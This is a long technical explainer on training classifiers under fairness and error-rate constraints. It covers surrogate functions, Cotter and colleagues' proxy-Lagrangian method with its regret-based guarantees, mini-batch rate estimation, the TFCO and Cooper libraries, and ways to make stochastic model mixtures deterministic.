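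These results depend partly on how one chooses the other settings. Lohaus and colleagues first chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy. When they instead chose the fairest of the reasonably accurate settings, the linear constraint did about as well as the best methods on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the result.

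Lohaus and colleagues' own remedy, SearchFair, keeps a convex surrogate without requiring it to reach a particular value. It adds the surrogate to the loss with a weight λ, trains a model, and measures the true gap by counting. The model typically favours one group at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1. The algorithm tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign, and repeats this ten times. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in the population changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere between two values of λ that give it opposite signs.

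On CelebA with a linear kernel, SearchFair reduced the true gap to 0.02 but raised the error rate from 16% to 19%. The linear measure of the same model was 0.42, so this nearly fair classifier would have failed a constraint on average scores. On Adult, SearchFair also closed the gap, but its error rate was 24%, no better than giving everybody the same label.

### Surrogates with no lowest value

A fixed or growing weight on an unbounded surrogate can also make the classifier much less accurate. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) demonstrated this on a small synthetic dataset in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*. An unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.89 and a gap of 0.33. Using average scores as the surrogate reduced the gap to 0.03 and the accuracy to 0.74. They then added a single outlier that the unconstrained classifier already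 labelled correctly. Reaching the same gap now lowered the accuracy to 0.53, because the outlier's very large score distorted its group's average even though it counted as only one positive decision.

They also proved that training can break down without any outliers. Suppose the training objective is the loss plus λ times the difference between the groups' mean scores, A minus B, and that some yes/no feature is more common in A than in B. Lowering the model's weight on that feature lowers A's mean score more than B's, so the surrogate falls. The ordinary loss rises, because people who have the feature and a positive label get worse and worse scores. For very negative weights, both changes are straight lines, and the steeper one wins. The surrogate wins when λ is greater than

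λ* = (share of all examples with the feature and a positive label) / (share of A with the feature − share of B with the feature)

If 2% of all examples have the feature and a positive label, and the feature occurs in 10% of A and 5% of B, then λ* = 0.4. Above that value, the objective has no minimum, and gradient descent can lower it forever by making one weight more negative. The true gap stops changing once everyone with the feature receives a negative decision, but the surrogate keeps falling.

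On Adult, the feature for working in protective services, such as policing, set the critical value at about 0.066. Only 4% of people in the data have that occupation, so the failure hardly affected the model's accuracy, but the probabilities it assigned to the true labels collapsed. Neural networks are at greater risk because they can learn a feature that makes the surrogate easy to lower. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a deep network on CelebA images from scratch, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately, and the average log-likelihood was a thousand times worse than with other surrogates. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were less affected.

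They propose three replacements:

- **The log-sigmoid sum** uses the logistic upper bound on both rates, with the rearrangement above to deal with the minus sign. It can never fall below a fixed value, and the outlier in the synthetic example had no effect on it.
- **The sigmoid** is bounded in both directions, which also prevents the breakdown. Because 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s), where σ is the sigmoid at k = 1, subtracting one sigmoid average from another and using the rearranged sum give the same constraint.
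- **The log-sigmoid difference** subtracts one logistic average from another. For a limit on the gap in false positive rates, this is equivalent to giving the negative examples in one group more weight in the ordinary loss and those in the other group less. It has weaker guarantees because the weights in the second group become negative if λ is too large.

The surrogate with the weakest guarantee did very well in their experiments. The log-sigmoid sum produced poorer probabilities, which they attribute to its penalty on confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, perhaps because it creates more local minima. Like SearchFair, their procedure increases λ until the counted gap is within the tolerance, regardless of the surrogate's numerical value. They do not use SearchFair's interval search because its proof requires a convex loss and an unbounded surrogate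 may break down before the gap changes sign.

### Measuring and closing the gap

For a difference of two rates, an error in the surrogate only matters if it affects the groups differently. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, define the "surrogate-fairness gap" as the true difference minus the surrogate difference. For a surrogate φ, this equals

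(average over A of I[s > 0] − φ(s)) − (average over B of I[s > 0] − φ(s))

If φ overstates both groups' rates by ten points, the errors cancel when the rates are compared, but they do not if one group has more examples with extreme scores. An unbounded surrogate puts no limit on how much such an example can contribute. Using logistic classifiers, Yao and colleagues found that these outliers made up 7.61% of examples on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending) and 0.82% on a bank marketing dataset. Almost all the outliers had positive decisions, so the errors on the two sides of the threshold did not balance out either.

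The first remedy Yao and colleagues propose is a sigmoid with adjustable sharpness k. If every score is far enough from the threshold for the sigmoid to be within γ of the correct 0 or 1, each group's average is off by at most γ, and the difference between groups by at most 2γ. A surrogate difference of at most ε then guarantees a true difference of at most ε + 2γ. In the ten-score example, the score closest to the threshold is −0.2, so γ is 0.45 at k = 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful. At k = 10, γ falls to 0.12. A few scores closer to the threshold have little effect in a large group, because each can shift the average of a group of n examples by at most 1/(2n). Yao and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a moderate k is enough, and warn that a very large k shrinks the gradients. In their tests on the three datasets, the adjustable sigmoid gave fairer results than the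 linear, hinge and logistic surrogates.

Their second remedy, the balanced surrogate, multiplies φ by a correction factor in one group. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 20%, but the surrogate averages are 0.45 and 0.35, so the surrogate difference is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Multiplying the second average by 0.714 lowers it to 0.25, which makes the difference correct for the current model. The factor becomes outdated as the model changes, so the algorithm alternates between training and recomputing the factor from the true counts. The correction helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair.

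Other bounded or better-matched surrogates came out around the same time. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes tanh(c·max(0, s)) with a small constant c, which tracked the true gap better than the linear surrogate on a two-dimensional toy dataset. This function is never above the indicator, and with c = 1 its average on the ten scores is 0.13. Its slope is zero at −0.2, so it does nothing to keep the example there from crossing the threshold. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) takes a more theoretical approach, constructing a surrogate constraint for which the trained model satisfies the true fairness constraint as the amount of data grows.

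A more recent proposal dispenses with weights and corrections, and makes the surrogate accurate enough to use as a strict constraint. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, start from the ramp and round off its two corners. The ramp consists of expressions of the form max(u, 0), and they replace each one with

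½ (u + √(u² + μ))

where a small positive μ controls the rounding. They tested this "smoothed step" and the sigmoid on Adult and on a dataset of law students. The constraint required the positive rate in each group to be at least δ times the rate in the other, as in the four-fifths rule of US employment law, where δ is 0.8.

Without extra sharpening, the models trained with the smoothed step came close to the requested ratio, but those trained with the sigmoid missed it by a wide margin. The scale of the scores probably explains the difference. The networks' outputs were already between 0 and 1, so subtracting a threshold of 0.5 would give scores between −0.5 and 0.5. On that range, the sigmoid only varies from 0.38 to 0.62, while the ramp goes from 0 to 1. Even if a model accepted everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the ratio of the sigmoid averages would be 0.61, enough to satisfy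 any δ up to 0.6.

When Khatti and colleagues multiplied the scores by 50, both surrogates produced ratios that closely matched the requested ones on the training data. They did not find the sharper functions harder to train with, despite the warning about large k, and two features of their setup may explain this. First, the scores they multiplied were outputs between 0 and 1, and the output function has a slope of ¼ near the threshold, so a factor of 50 corresponds to a k of only about 12 on the raw scores there. Second, the training sets were large, with 26,048 people in Adult and 16,638 in the law school data, and the main experiments computed each gradient from the full set. Small batches would contain far fewer examples close enough to the threshold to contribute much to the gradient.

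## Letting the true rate set the pressure: the proxy-Lagrangian

Most of the trouble with surrogates comes from treating their value as the error rate. Lagrangian training can avoid this, because updating θ requires a constraint's slope but updating λ requires only its value. Cotter and colleagues therefore use the surrogate only for the model player's update of θ, and use the true rate to update λ. They credit Seungil You, a co-author of their longer 2018 paper, with first asking whether this was possible.

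The ten negative examples from earlier, with a false positive rate of 20% and a limit of 25%, show the difference. Let λ and its step size both be 1, so an update adds the constraint's value to λ.

| Value used to update λ | Rate or average | Minus the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.54 | +0.29 | 1.29 |
| Sigmoid, k = 1 | 0.32 | +0.07 | 1.07 |
| True count | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The first two rows are examples of the relaxed Lagrangian, which uses the surrogate in both updates. With the hinge, λ rises as though the model were far over its limit, and it keeps rising until the hinge average falls to 0.25. In the earlier example, the average reached that level only at a true rate of 10%. With the true count, λ falls because the model's true rate is five percentage points below the limit.

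A surrogate can also underestimate the true rate. In the earlier example, where the true rate is 30% and the sigmoid average is 0.16, the relaxed Lagrangian would lower λ from 1 to 0.91 even though the model violates the limit. Using the true rate instead would raise λ to 1.05.

### What the proxy still has to do

Once the count controls λ, the proxy affects training only through its slope. Subtracting 0.34 from the hinge average would make it match the true rate on the ten scores, but would not change any update. Multiplying the proxy by ten matters little in the long run, because λ can settle at a tenth of its former value.

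Tightening the limit to 15% shows both updates at work, because the rate of 20% now violates it. The only parameter in this example is the shift b added to every score, and the ordinary loss is left out for now. The count raises λ by 0.05 per step. Five of the ten scores are above −1, so the hinge average has a slope of 0.5 with respect to b, and each parameter step lowers b by 0.5 × λ × η_θ. (The slope drops to 0.4 when the score of −0.8 falls below −1.) Once b is below −0.4, the example that started at 0.4 is no longer a false positive. The rate is then 10%, and λ starts to fall. The hinge average is still about 0.36, so the relaxed Lagrangian would keep raising λ.

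When the ordinary loss is included again, the scores may drift back up as λ falls. Ten examples cannot have a false positive rate of exactly 15%, so the model may keep moving between 10% and 20%. This is one reason the theory of the method deals with mixtures of models.

The multiplier can correct the strength of the proxy, but not its direction. The hinge pushes equally on all scores above −1, and three of the five examples it pushes down here are already true negatives. Pushing those three down further can lower accuracy without removing any errors. Some proxies fail completely. A sigmoid with k = 50 has almost no slope on these scores, so λ would rise with little effect on the model. With average scores as the proxy for a fairness constraint, λ could also keep rising without closing the true gap.

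### Two functions and one set of weights

In the ordinary Lagrangian, both players work on the same function. With proxies, each player needs a separate one. For m constraints, Cotter and colleagues define

L_θ(θ,λ) = λ₁g₀(θ) + λ₂g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁g̃ₘ(θ)

L_λ(θ,λ) = λ₂g₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁gₘ(θ)

and call them proxy-Lagrangians. The model player chooses θ to make L_θ small, and the multiplier player chooses λ to make L_λ large. Each proxy constraint g̃ᵢ is a smooth function that is never below the original gᵢ. The numbering of the weights differs from the earlier formula, because λ₁ now belongs to the ordinary loss and the constraints start at λ₂. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

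This restriction doesn't limit the model player, since only the ratios between the weights affect which θ is best. For example, dividing g₀ + 3g̃₁ by 4 gives 0.25g₀ + 0.75g̃₁, which has its minimum at the same θ. An ordinary multiplier of 3 therefore corresponds to weights of 0.25 and 0.75. In general, the ordinary multiplier for constraint i equals λᵢ₊₁/λ₁.

Requiring the weights to sum to one makes the theory easier. Ordinary multipliers can grow without bound, so Cotter and colleagues' proofs for the ordinary Lagrangian need a cap on the multipliers' sum, and someone has to choose it. Weights that sum to one are already bounded, and the ratio λᵢ₊₁/λ₁ can still become as large as necessary when λ₁ approaches zero.

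The weight on the loss, λ₁, also indicates whether the model is feasible. L_λ has no term with λ₁, so any weight placed there contributes 0. If two constraints have values +0.05 and −0.10, the multiplier player does best by putting all the weight on the violated one, which gives L_λ = 0.05 and λ₁ = 0. If the values are −0.05 and −0.10, any weight on a constraint makes L_λ negative, so the best choice is λ₁ = 1. In practice the weights change gradually, so λ₁ shrinks while the model violates a constraint and grows while it meets all of them by a margin. Cotter and colleagues' final classifier picks at random from the models produced during training, each with probability proportional to λ₁ at that step.

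### The algorithm line by line

Instead of updating the weights directly, the algorithm derives them from a square matrix M with m + 1 rows and columns, one for the loss and one for each constraint. Every column sums to one, and at the start every entry is 1/(m + 1). Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute λ as the stationary distribution of M, meaning the weights that stay the same when multiplied by M, so that Mλ = λ.
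2. Estimate the slope of L_θ with respect to θ from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. This slope combines the slopes of the loss and the proxy constraints, using the weights in λ.
3. Estimate the slope of L_λ with respect to λ, also from a mini-batch. This is the list Δ = (0, g₁, …, gₘ), with a zero for the loss and the counted value of each constraint.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ with step size η_θ. If θ leaves the permitted range, move it to the nearest permitted point.
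5. Multiply the entry in row j and column i of M by exp(η_λ Δⱼ λᵢ).
6. Divide each column of M by its sum, so that it again sums to one.

With the single limit of 25% on the ten examples, M has four entries of 0.5, and the loss and the constraint each have a weight of 0.5. Take η_λ = 10, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see. The false positive rate is 20%, so Δ = (0, −0.05). The top row of M, for the loss, does not change, because exp(0) = 1. Multiplying the bottom row by exp(10 × −0.05 × 0.5) = 0.78 reduces its entries to 0.39. Dividing each column by its sum gives 0.562 at the top and 0.438 at the bottom, which are also the new weights. The corresponding ordinary multiplier, 0.438/0.562, has fallen from 1 to 0.78.

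Suppose the next parameter step raises the rate to 30%, so the constraint is +0.05. The bottom entry grows by a factor of exp(10 × 0.05 × 0.562) = 1.32 in the left column and exp(10 × 0.05 × 0.438) = 1.24 in the right. After normalisation, the left column is (0.492, 0.508) and the right is (0.508, 0.492). The stationary distribution returns to (0.5, 0.5).

Step 5 multiplies the entries, so they always stay positive. Cotter and colleagues implemented this step by adding η_λ Δⱼ λᵢ to the logarithm of each entry, using AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its own step sizes. The matrix adds very little overhead. With 50 constraints it has 2,601 entries, and even a small neural network can have more parameters than that.

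### External and swap regret

The matrix is there to control swap regret. A player's regret is how much better the player could have done in hindsight. External regret compares the player's actual choices with the best single choice, kept throughout training. Swap regret compares them with the best replacement rule, which names a substitute for each option and applies it wherever that option appeared. For example, a rule might move any weight on the loss to constraint A and leave the other weights unchanged.

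As an example where the difference matters, suppose a classifier must keep its false positive rate at or below 25% in each of two countries, A and B, and training lasts only two steps. The classifier's false positive rates are 35% in A and 15% in B at step 1, and the reverse at step 2.

| Step | All the weight is on | Constraint A | Constraint B | L_λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the loss | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
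| 2 | constraint B | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The multiplier player's total is 0.10. Keeping all the weight on any one of the loss, A or B for both steps would have given a total of 0, so the player has no positive external regret. But replacing the loss with constraint A would have given 0.10 at step 1 and left step 2 unchanged, for a total of 0.20. The swap regret is therefore 0.10.

This missed improvement affects the final classifier, which is drawn in proportion to λ₁. Only the model from step 1 had any weight on the loss, so the draw always selects it, and its false positive rate in A is 35%. Low external regret allowed this result, but low swap regret would have ruled it out.

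The problem arises only with two or more constraints. With one constraint, the only options are the loss and the constraint. Always choosing the constraint instead moves only the weight that was on the loss, so it is the same as the rule that replaces the loss with the constraint. Low external regret therefore implies low swap regret.

Cotter and colleagues use a construction by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks that turns a method with low external regret into one with low swap regret by running several copies of it. Each column of M is one copy. For instance, the column for the loss gives more weight to options that would have been good replacements for the loss. The factor λᵢ in step 5 makes column i change faster when option i has more weight, because replacing it would then have made more difference. That is why the left column moved further in the example. The condition Mλ = λ keeps the copies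 consistent with one another, in that redistributing each option's weight according to its column leaves the overall weights unchanged.

The model player only needs low external regret, which means that its sequence of models does about as well on L_θ as the best single θ would have done against the same weights. Gradient descent is guaranteed to achieve this when the loss and the proxies are convex, but not when the model is a neural network.

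### The simple proxy variant

The split between slopes and counts also works with ordinary multipliers, without the matrix or the requirement that the weights sum to one. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues recommend this version to practitioners as an easier alternative to the full method:

```
choose starting parameters θ
set λᵢ to 0 for every constraint i

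repeat T times:
    draw a mini-batch for the loss and for each constraint
    vᵢ ← value of gᵢ(θ), from the true counts
    d  ← slope of g₀(θ) + Σ λᵢ g̃ᵢ(θ) with respect to θ,
         where each g̃ᵢ uses hinges in place of indicators
    θ  ← θ − η_θ × d
    λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η_λ × vᵢ)
    at regular intervals, save θ

return the best of the saved models
```

The caption of Algorithm 4 in the 2018 paper mistakenly assigns the original constraints to θ and the proxies to λ, which would leave the parameter update without a usable gradient. The paper's advice to practitioners assigns them correctly, as does the pseudocode above.

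Cotter and colleagues choose among the saved models by ranking them twice, once by training loss and once by largest constraint violation. A model's score is the worse of its two ranks, and they pick the model with the lowest score. For example, a model with the third-lowest loss and the tenth-smallest violation scores 10. The procedure returns a single model, which is easier to test and deploy than a random mixture, but it requires storing the candidates until training ends, though saving less often reduces the storage.

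This variant lacks the proxy-Lagrangian's guarantees. Its multiplier update is designed for low external regret, so in principle the variant could have the problem shown in the two-country example. Cotter and colleagues say the variant "makes intuitive sense, and works well in practice".

### Estimating rates from mini-batches

Both versions estimate the constraints from mini-batches, because counting errors on the full dataset at every step would be slow. For a limit on false positives, the batch for the constraint should come from the negative examples. If every negative is equally likely to be drawn, the rate in the batch is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the dataset. The multiplier update adds up these estimates, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel over many steps. They don't cancel in the same way under a penalty of the form max(0, g), where g is the estimated violation,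 because the penalty counts overestimates in full but replaces any estimate below zero with zero.

Low error rates make the estimates noisy. At a rate of 20%, a batch of 256 negatives contains about 51 false positives, and the typical error of the estimate is 2.5 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of that size contains 0.26 false positives on average, and 77% of batches contain none.

Suppose that 0.1% is also the limit. A batch without false positives then gives g = −0.001 and lowers λ slightly. A batch with one false positive has a rate of 0.39% and raises λ by almost three times as much. The average change is zero because the model is exactly at its limit, but a single batch gives a poor estimate of the true rate. It takes about 39 batches to see ten false positives, so η_λ has to be small enough for λ to average over many batches, but λ then also responds slowly to a real violation.

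Ordinary multipliers cannot go below zero, which introduces a small bias. When λ is 0, a batch with a low rate cannot reduce it, but a batch with a high rate can still increase it. A model that narrowly meets its limit may therefore keep a slightly positive λ. The slope of the proxy is usually less noisy than the count, because every negative example that scores above −1 contributes to the hinge, not only the false positives.

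Small groups cause a similar difficulty. Google's *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (2020) describes a toxic-comment classifier that tended to flag harmless comments about sexuality. Only 1.3% of the dataset's comments mention a term related to the subject, and many of those are labelled toxic, so the model had learned to treat the subject as a sign of toxicity. A batch of 256 comments from the full dataset would include about three from this group, and about one batch in 29 would include none, leaving the group's rate undefined for that batch.

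Google limited the false positive rates for sexuality, gender identity, religion and race, using a rebalanced dataset for the constraints and the original dataset for the loss. The false positive rates for all four topics fell substantially. Rebalancing changes how often each group appears, but it doesn't distort the rate within a group as long as every example in the group is equally likely to be drawn. It does distort a rate that covers several groups, so a limit on the overall false positive rate would need batches from the original data.

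### Software

The first public implementation was a module in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Its documentation, Google's *constrained optimization*, explains the method with a classifier that must have a recall of at least 90%. The user supplies two versions of the constraint, one based on the number of true positives and the other on a hinge approximation. In the notation used here, with P as the set of positive examples, they are

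g(θ) = p⁻(P) − 0.10

g̃(θ) = (average over P of max(0, 1 − s)) − 0.10

where s is an example's score. The hinge is the mirror image of the one for false positives, because here the errors are positive examples with scores below zero. TensorFlow's *Module* page for version 1.15 lists one optimiser based on external regret and two based on swap regret, of which one updates the matrix by addition and the other by multiplication.

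Google Research made the code a separate library, *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)*, in 2019. It works with TensorFlow 1.14 and later, including TensorFlow 2. Users can still write both versions of a constraint themselves, or they can use the library's "rate helpers" to express a limit in terms of rates such as recall. As of mid-2026, Google Research had last changed the code in July 2021.

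Cooper, the PyTorch library by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, also supports proxy constraints. For each constraint, a user can provide a differentiable violation, which Cooper uses to update the model, and a "strict" violation, which it uses to update the multiplier. With ordinary gradient steps on the multipliers, this gives the simple proxy variant. Cooper is mainly intended for mini-batch deep learning, according to its documentation, but the user still has to choose which dataset each constraint's batch comes from.

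Cooper is the more recent of the two libraries. Version 1.0.1, released on 3 April 2025 (PyPI, *recent updates for cooper-optim*, 2025), was still the latest in spring 2026. Gallego-Posada and colleagues presented the library at a NeurIPS workshop on constrained optimisation in 2025. For a new PyTorch project, the practical choice is between using Cooper and writing the short loop above by hand. The full proxy-Lagrangian takes more work because it also needs the matrix and its stationary distribution.

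## What has been proved, and why the answer may be a mixture of models

A constrained problem can have a best solution that Lagrangian training never settles on. One example is minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, where x is a single parameter between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x and the constraint function is g(x) = sin x − 0.6. Both functions are smooth, so missing gradients don't cause the difficulty.

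As x grows over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises. The best permitted x is therefore the largest one, where sin x is exactly 0.6. That is x = 0.644, with a loss of 0.8. The Lagrangian is

L(x,λ) = cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6)

For any fixed λ, L is concave (it curves downwards throughout), so its lowest point is at one end of the range. L equals 1 − 0.6λ at x = 0 and 0.4λ at x = π/2. If λ is below 1, the model player's best choice is x = π/2, which exceeds the limit by 0.4, so λ rises. If λ is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which is 0.6 below the limit, so λ falls. This cycle can repeat forever. At λ = 0.75, the slope of L is zero at x = 0.644, but L is at its maximum there, so this is the model player's worst choice.

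Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. They report that plain gradient steps either oscillate around the solution or stop at an end of the range. They got x to settle at 0.644 by damping the multiplier updates, so that λ responds to changes in the violation as well as to its size.

### Pure and mixed equilibria

A pure equilibrium is one x and one λ such that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The cosine example has none. Even at λ = 1, where x = 0 and x = π/2 are equally good for the model player, the multiplier player could do better by lowering λ if x is 0 or raising it if x is π/2.

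In a mixed equilibrium, the players can choose at random. Let λ be 1, and let x be π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average of sin x is then 0.6, so the constraint averages zero and the multiplier player gains nothing by changing λ. The model player also gains nothing by changing how it chooses x. The average loss is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, half the loss of the best single answer.

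The loss is lower because the mixture meets the limit only on average, and 60% of the draws exceed it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. A false positive rate is an average over many decisions, so a mixture often makes sense for a limit on that rate. In the ten-score example, if one model has a rate of 10%, another has 20%, and each makes half the decisions, the expected rate is exactly 15%, which no single model could have. This kind of mixture, called a stochastic classifier, draws one of its models at random for each new example. If an organisation instead draws one model and keeps it, the average no longer describes the model in use.

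Cotter and colleagues proved that a problem with m constraints has a mixed equilibrium with at most m + 1 models and a single, non-random λ. The cosine example has one constraint and needs two values of x, the most the bound allows. The proof assumes continuous constraints, so it does not cover rates computed by counting. Their main theorem does not make that assumption.

### The theorem

Because L_θ and L_λ are different functions, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. No efficient algorithm is known for finding a mixed equilibrium of such games in general. Cotter and colleagues therefore require only that both players have low regret, in the senses explained in the previous section. Suppose that T steps of training produce the models θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ and the weights λ⁽¹⁾, …, λ⁽ᵀ⁾. The theorem uses these quantities:

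- ε_θ is the model player's external regret on L_θ, averaged over the steps.
- ε_λ is the multiplier player's swap regret on L_λ, averaged over the steps.
- λ̄₁ is the average weight on the ordinary loss during training.
- θ̄ is a random model, equal to θ⁽ᵗ⁾ with probability proportional to λ₁⁽ᵗ⁾, the weight on the loss at step t.
- θ* is the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy all the proxy constraints.

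Writing E for the average over the random choice of θ̄, the theorem states that

E[g₀(θ̄)] ≤ g₀(θ*) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₁

E[gᵢ(θ̄)] ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₁ for every constraint i

The first line bounds the mixture's loss, and the second bounds its violation of the original constraints. If both regrets shrink towards zero while λ̄₁ does not, the mixture meets the original constraints on average and its loss is no higher than that of θ*.

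The proof of the second line depends on swap regret. Consider the rule "whenever there is weight on the loss, move it to constraint i". Weight on the loss contributes nothing to L_λ, so at step t the rule would have added λ₁⁽ᵗ⁾gᵢ(θ⁽ᵗ⁾). By the definition of swap regret, no replacement rule can gain more than ε_λ on average, so

(1/T) Σ λ₁⁽ᵗ⁾ gᵢ(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ ε_λ

Dividing both sides by λ̄₁ turns the left side into the average of gᵢ over the random model, because θ̄ is drawn in proportion to λ₁.

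In the earlier example with two countries, the total swap regret was 0.10 over two steps, or 0.05 per step, and λ̄₁ was 0.5. The theorem therefore allows a violation of up to 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. The chosen model exceeded its limit in country A by exactly this amount.

The proof of the first line starts from the fact that the multiplier player could have kept all the weight on the loss, which would have made L_λ zero throughout. Low regret therefore means that L_λ averages at least −ε_λ. Each proxy is at least as large as its original constraint, so the weighted sum of the proxies also averages at least −ε_λ. This step is why the proxies must be upper bounds.

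The model player's regret then gives a comparison with θ*. Against the same weights, θ* would have had an average L_θ of at most λ̄₁g₀(θ*), because its proxy terms are all zero or negative. The actual average can be at most ε_θ higher, so

(1/T) Σ λ₁⁽ᵗ⁾ g₀(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − ε_λ ≤ λ̄₁ g₀(θ*) + ε_θ

Moving ε_λ to the right and dividing by λ̄₁ gives the first line of the theorem.

Both bounds are useless if λ̄₁ is close to zero. To rule this out, Cotter and colleagues assume that some model satisfies every proxy constraint with a margin of γ. If the loss can vary by at most B between models, then

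λ̄₁ ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B)

A small margin γ makes the guarantee much weaker. For example, with γ = 0.05, B = 1 and both regrets equal to 0.001, λ̄₁ is at least 0.046. The theorem then allows a violation of up to 2.2 percentage points, about 22 times the regret.

### How much the guarantee delivers

The theorem guarantees that the mixture satisfies the original limits, up to the regret term, but it compares the mixture's loss only with that of the best model under the stricter proxies. In the ten-score example, the theorem allows a loss as high as that of the model that meets the hinge limit, even though the actual limit permits more false positives and perhaps a lower loss.

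Cotter and colleagues concede that the guarantee on the loss is "no better than" what the relaxed Lagrangian would give. They argue for proxies on the grounds that the original constraints permit more models for training to choose from. That is a reason to expect better results, but the theorem does not prove that proxies produce them.

Sometimes no model satisfies the proxies. The hinge versions of the two-sided equal opportunity constraint, for instance, cannot both be satisfied. In that case θ* does not exist and λ̄₁ has no lower bound, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. An ordinary sigmoid can fall below the indicator, which invalidates the proof of the bound on the loss and of the lower bound on λ̄₁.

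Whether training achieves low regret depends on the model and the optimiser:

| Model and training method | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Loss and proxies convex in θ, as for a linear classifier with hinges; stochastic gradient steps | With high probability, both regrets are at most a constant divided by √T |
| Any model; an idealised optimiser that always gets within ρ of the lowest possible L_θ | ε_θ is at most ρ, and ε_λ is at most a constant divided by √T |
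| Neural network; stochastic gradient steps | No bound on ε_θ |

The original constraints can be non-convex and discontinuous in all three cases. The constants are large in the first case. For a single limit of 25%, the published formula requires about 370 million steps to guarantee an ε_λ of 0.001 with 95% probability. After 5,000 steps, the length of one of the 2018 experiments, it guarantees only 0.27. These are worst-case figures, and actual training may do much better.

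The idealised optimiser is assumed to handle non-convex models, although nobody has such an optimiser for neural networks in general. It needs fewer steps, about three million for the same ε_λ, but each step means training a model almost perfectly from start to finish.

With a neural network and ordinary gradient steps, the bound on the multiplier player's regret still holds, because it does not depend on how the other player chooses θ. But without a bound on ε_θ, λ̄₁ could shrink along with the regret. Cotter and colleagues say that their practical procedure has no guarantees on non-convex problems, but they hope that training will still produce enough good models to choose from.

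### Shrinking the mixture

A mixture of all T models would be impractical, since T may be in the thousands. Cotter and colleagues reduce it with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the probabilities p₁, …, p_T of using each saved model:

minimise Σ pₜ g₀(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) subject to Σ pₜ gᵢ(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ ε for every i

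The probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to one, and ε is a small permitted violation. The parameters are fixed at this stage, so the program needs no gradients and can use the original counts. It only requires measuring the loss and error rates of each saved model once.

Suppose training produced four models, and the limit on false positives is 25%:

| Saved model | False positive rate | Loss |
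|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.40 |
| B | 20% | 0.36 |
| C | 30% | 0.28 |
| D | 40% | 0.25 |

Using all four models equally often gives a false positive rate of 25% and an average loss of 0.3225. The linear program's solution is to use A for a quarter of the decisions and C for the rest, which keeps the false positive rate at 25% and lowers the average loss to 0.31. The best single model within the limit is B, with a loss of 0.36.

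The solution needs at most m + 1 models because a linear program with a solution always has one at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, at least T of the conditions on the T unknown probabilities hold as equalities. One of these requires the probabilities to add up to one, and at most m are rate limits, so at least T − m − 1 of the probabilities must be zero. If some of the limits hold with room to spare, even fewer models remain. In an experiment on four corrupted versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, the program kept one of 100 saved models.

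If ε is at least as large as the original mixture's violation, that mixture is among the program's allowed solutions, so the shrunken mixture is at least as good on the training data. In practice, Cotter and colleagues search for the smallest ε for which the program has a solution. This also works for neural networks, though the saved models limit how good the result can be.

### Objections to random decisions

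Even a mixture of two models has disadvantages. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If the 1% of failures are random, a spammer who sends the same message 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one copy through. Random decisions are also hard to test and debug, and they can treat two identical people differently, or the same person differently on two occasions. Still, people sometimes accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works.

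Thresholding removes the randomness by making a positive decision whenever the mixture would do so more than half the time, but the resulting classifier can violate the constraint. In the mixture of A and C, model C has a probability of 75%, so the thresholded classifier always makes the same decision as C and has C's false positive rate of 30%.

Hashing preserves the rates better. A hash function turns an example's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same features. The classifier makes a positive decision if the mixture's probability of a positive decision is at least that number. Over many different examples, its rates are close to the mixture's. But two almost identical examples can get very different numbers, so a spammer could keep altering the spaces in a message until it got through.

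Variable binning is a compromise that groups similar examples into clusters and divides each cluster among the models in proportion to their probabilities. With A and C, a quarter of each cluster would go to A and three quarters to C. Using fewer clusters treats similar examples more consistently but usually reproduces the rates less accurately.

Cotter and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets, using mixtures of three to five linear classifiers produced by proxy-Lagrangian training. The objective was the sum of four true positive rates, measured at different false positive rates. On data about law students, thresholding changed this sum by 0.099 on the test set and hashing changed it by only 0.001, while variable binning left it unchanged to three decimals. On COMPAS, thresholding did about as well as the other two methods.

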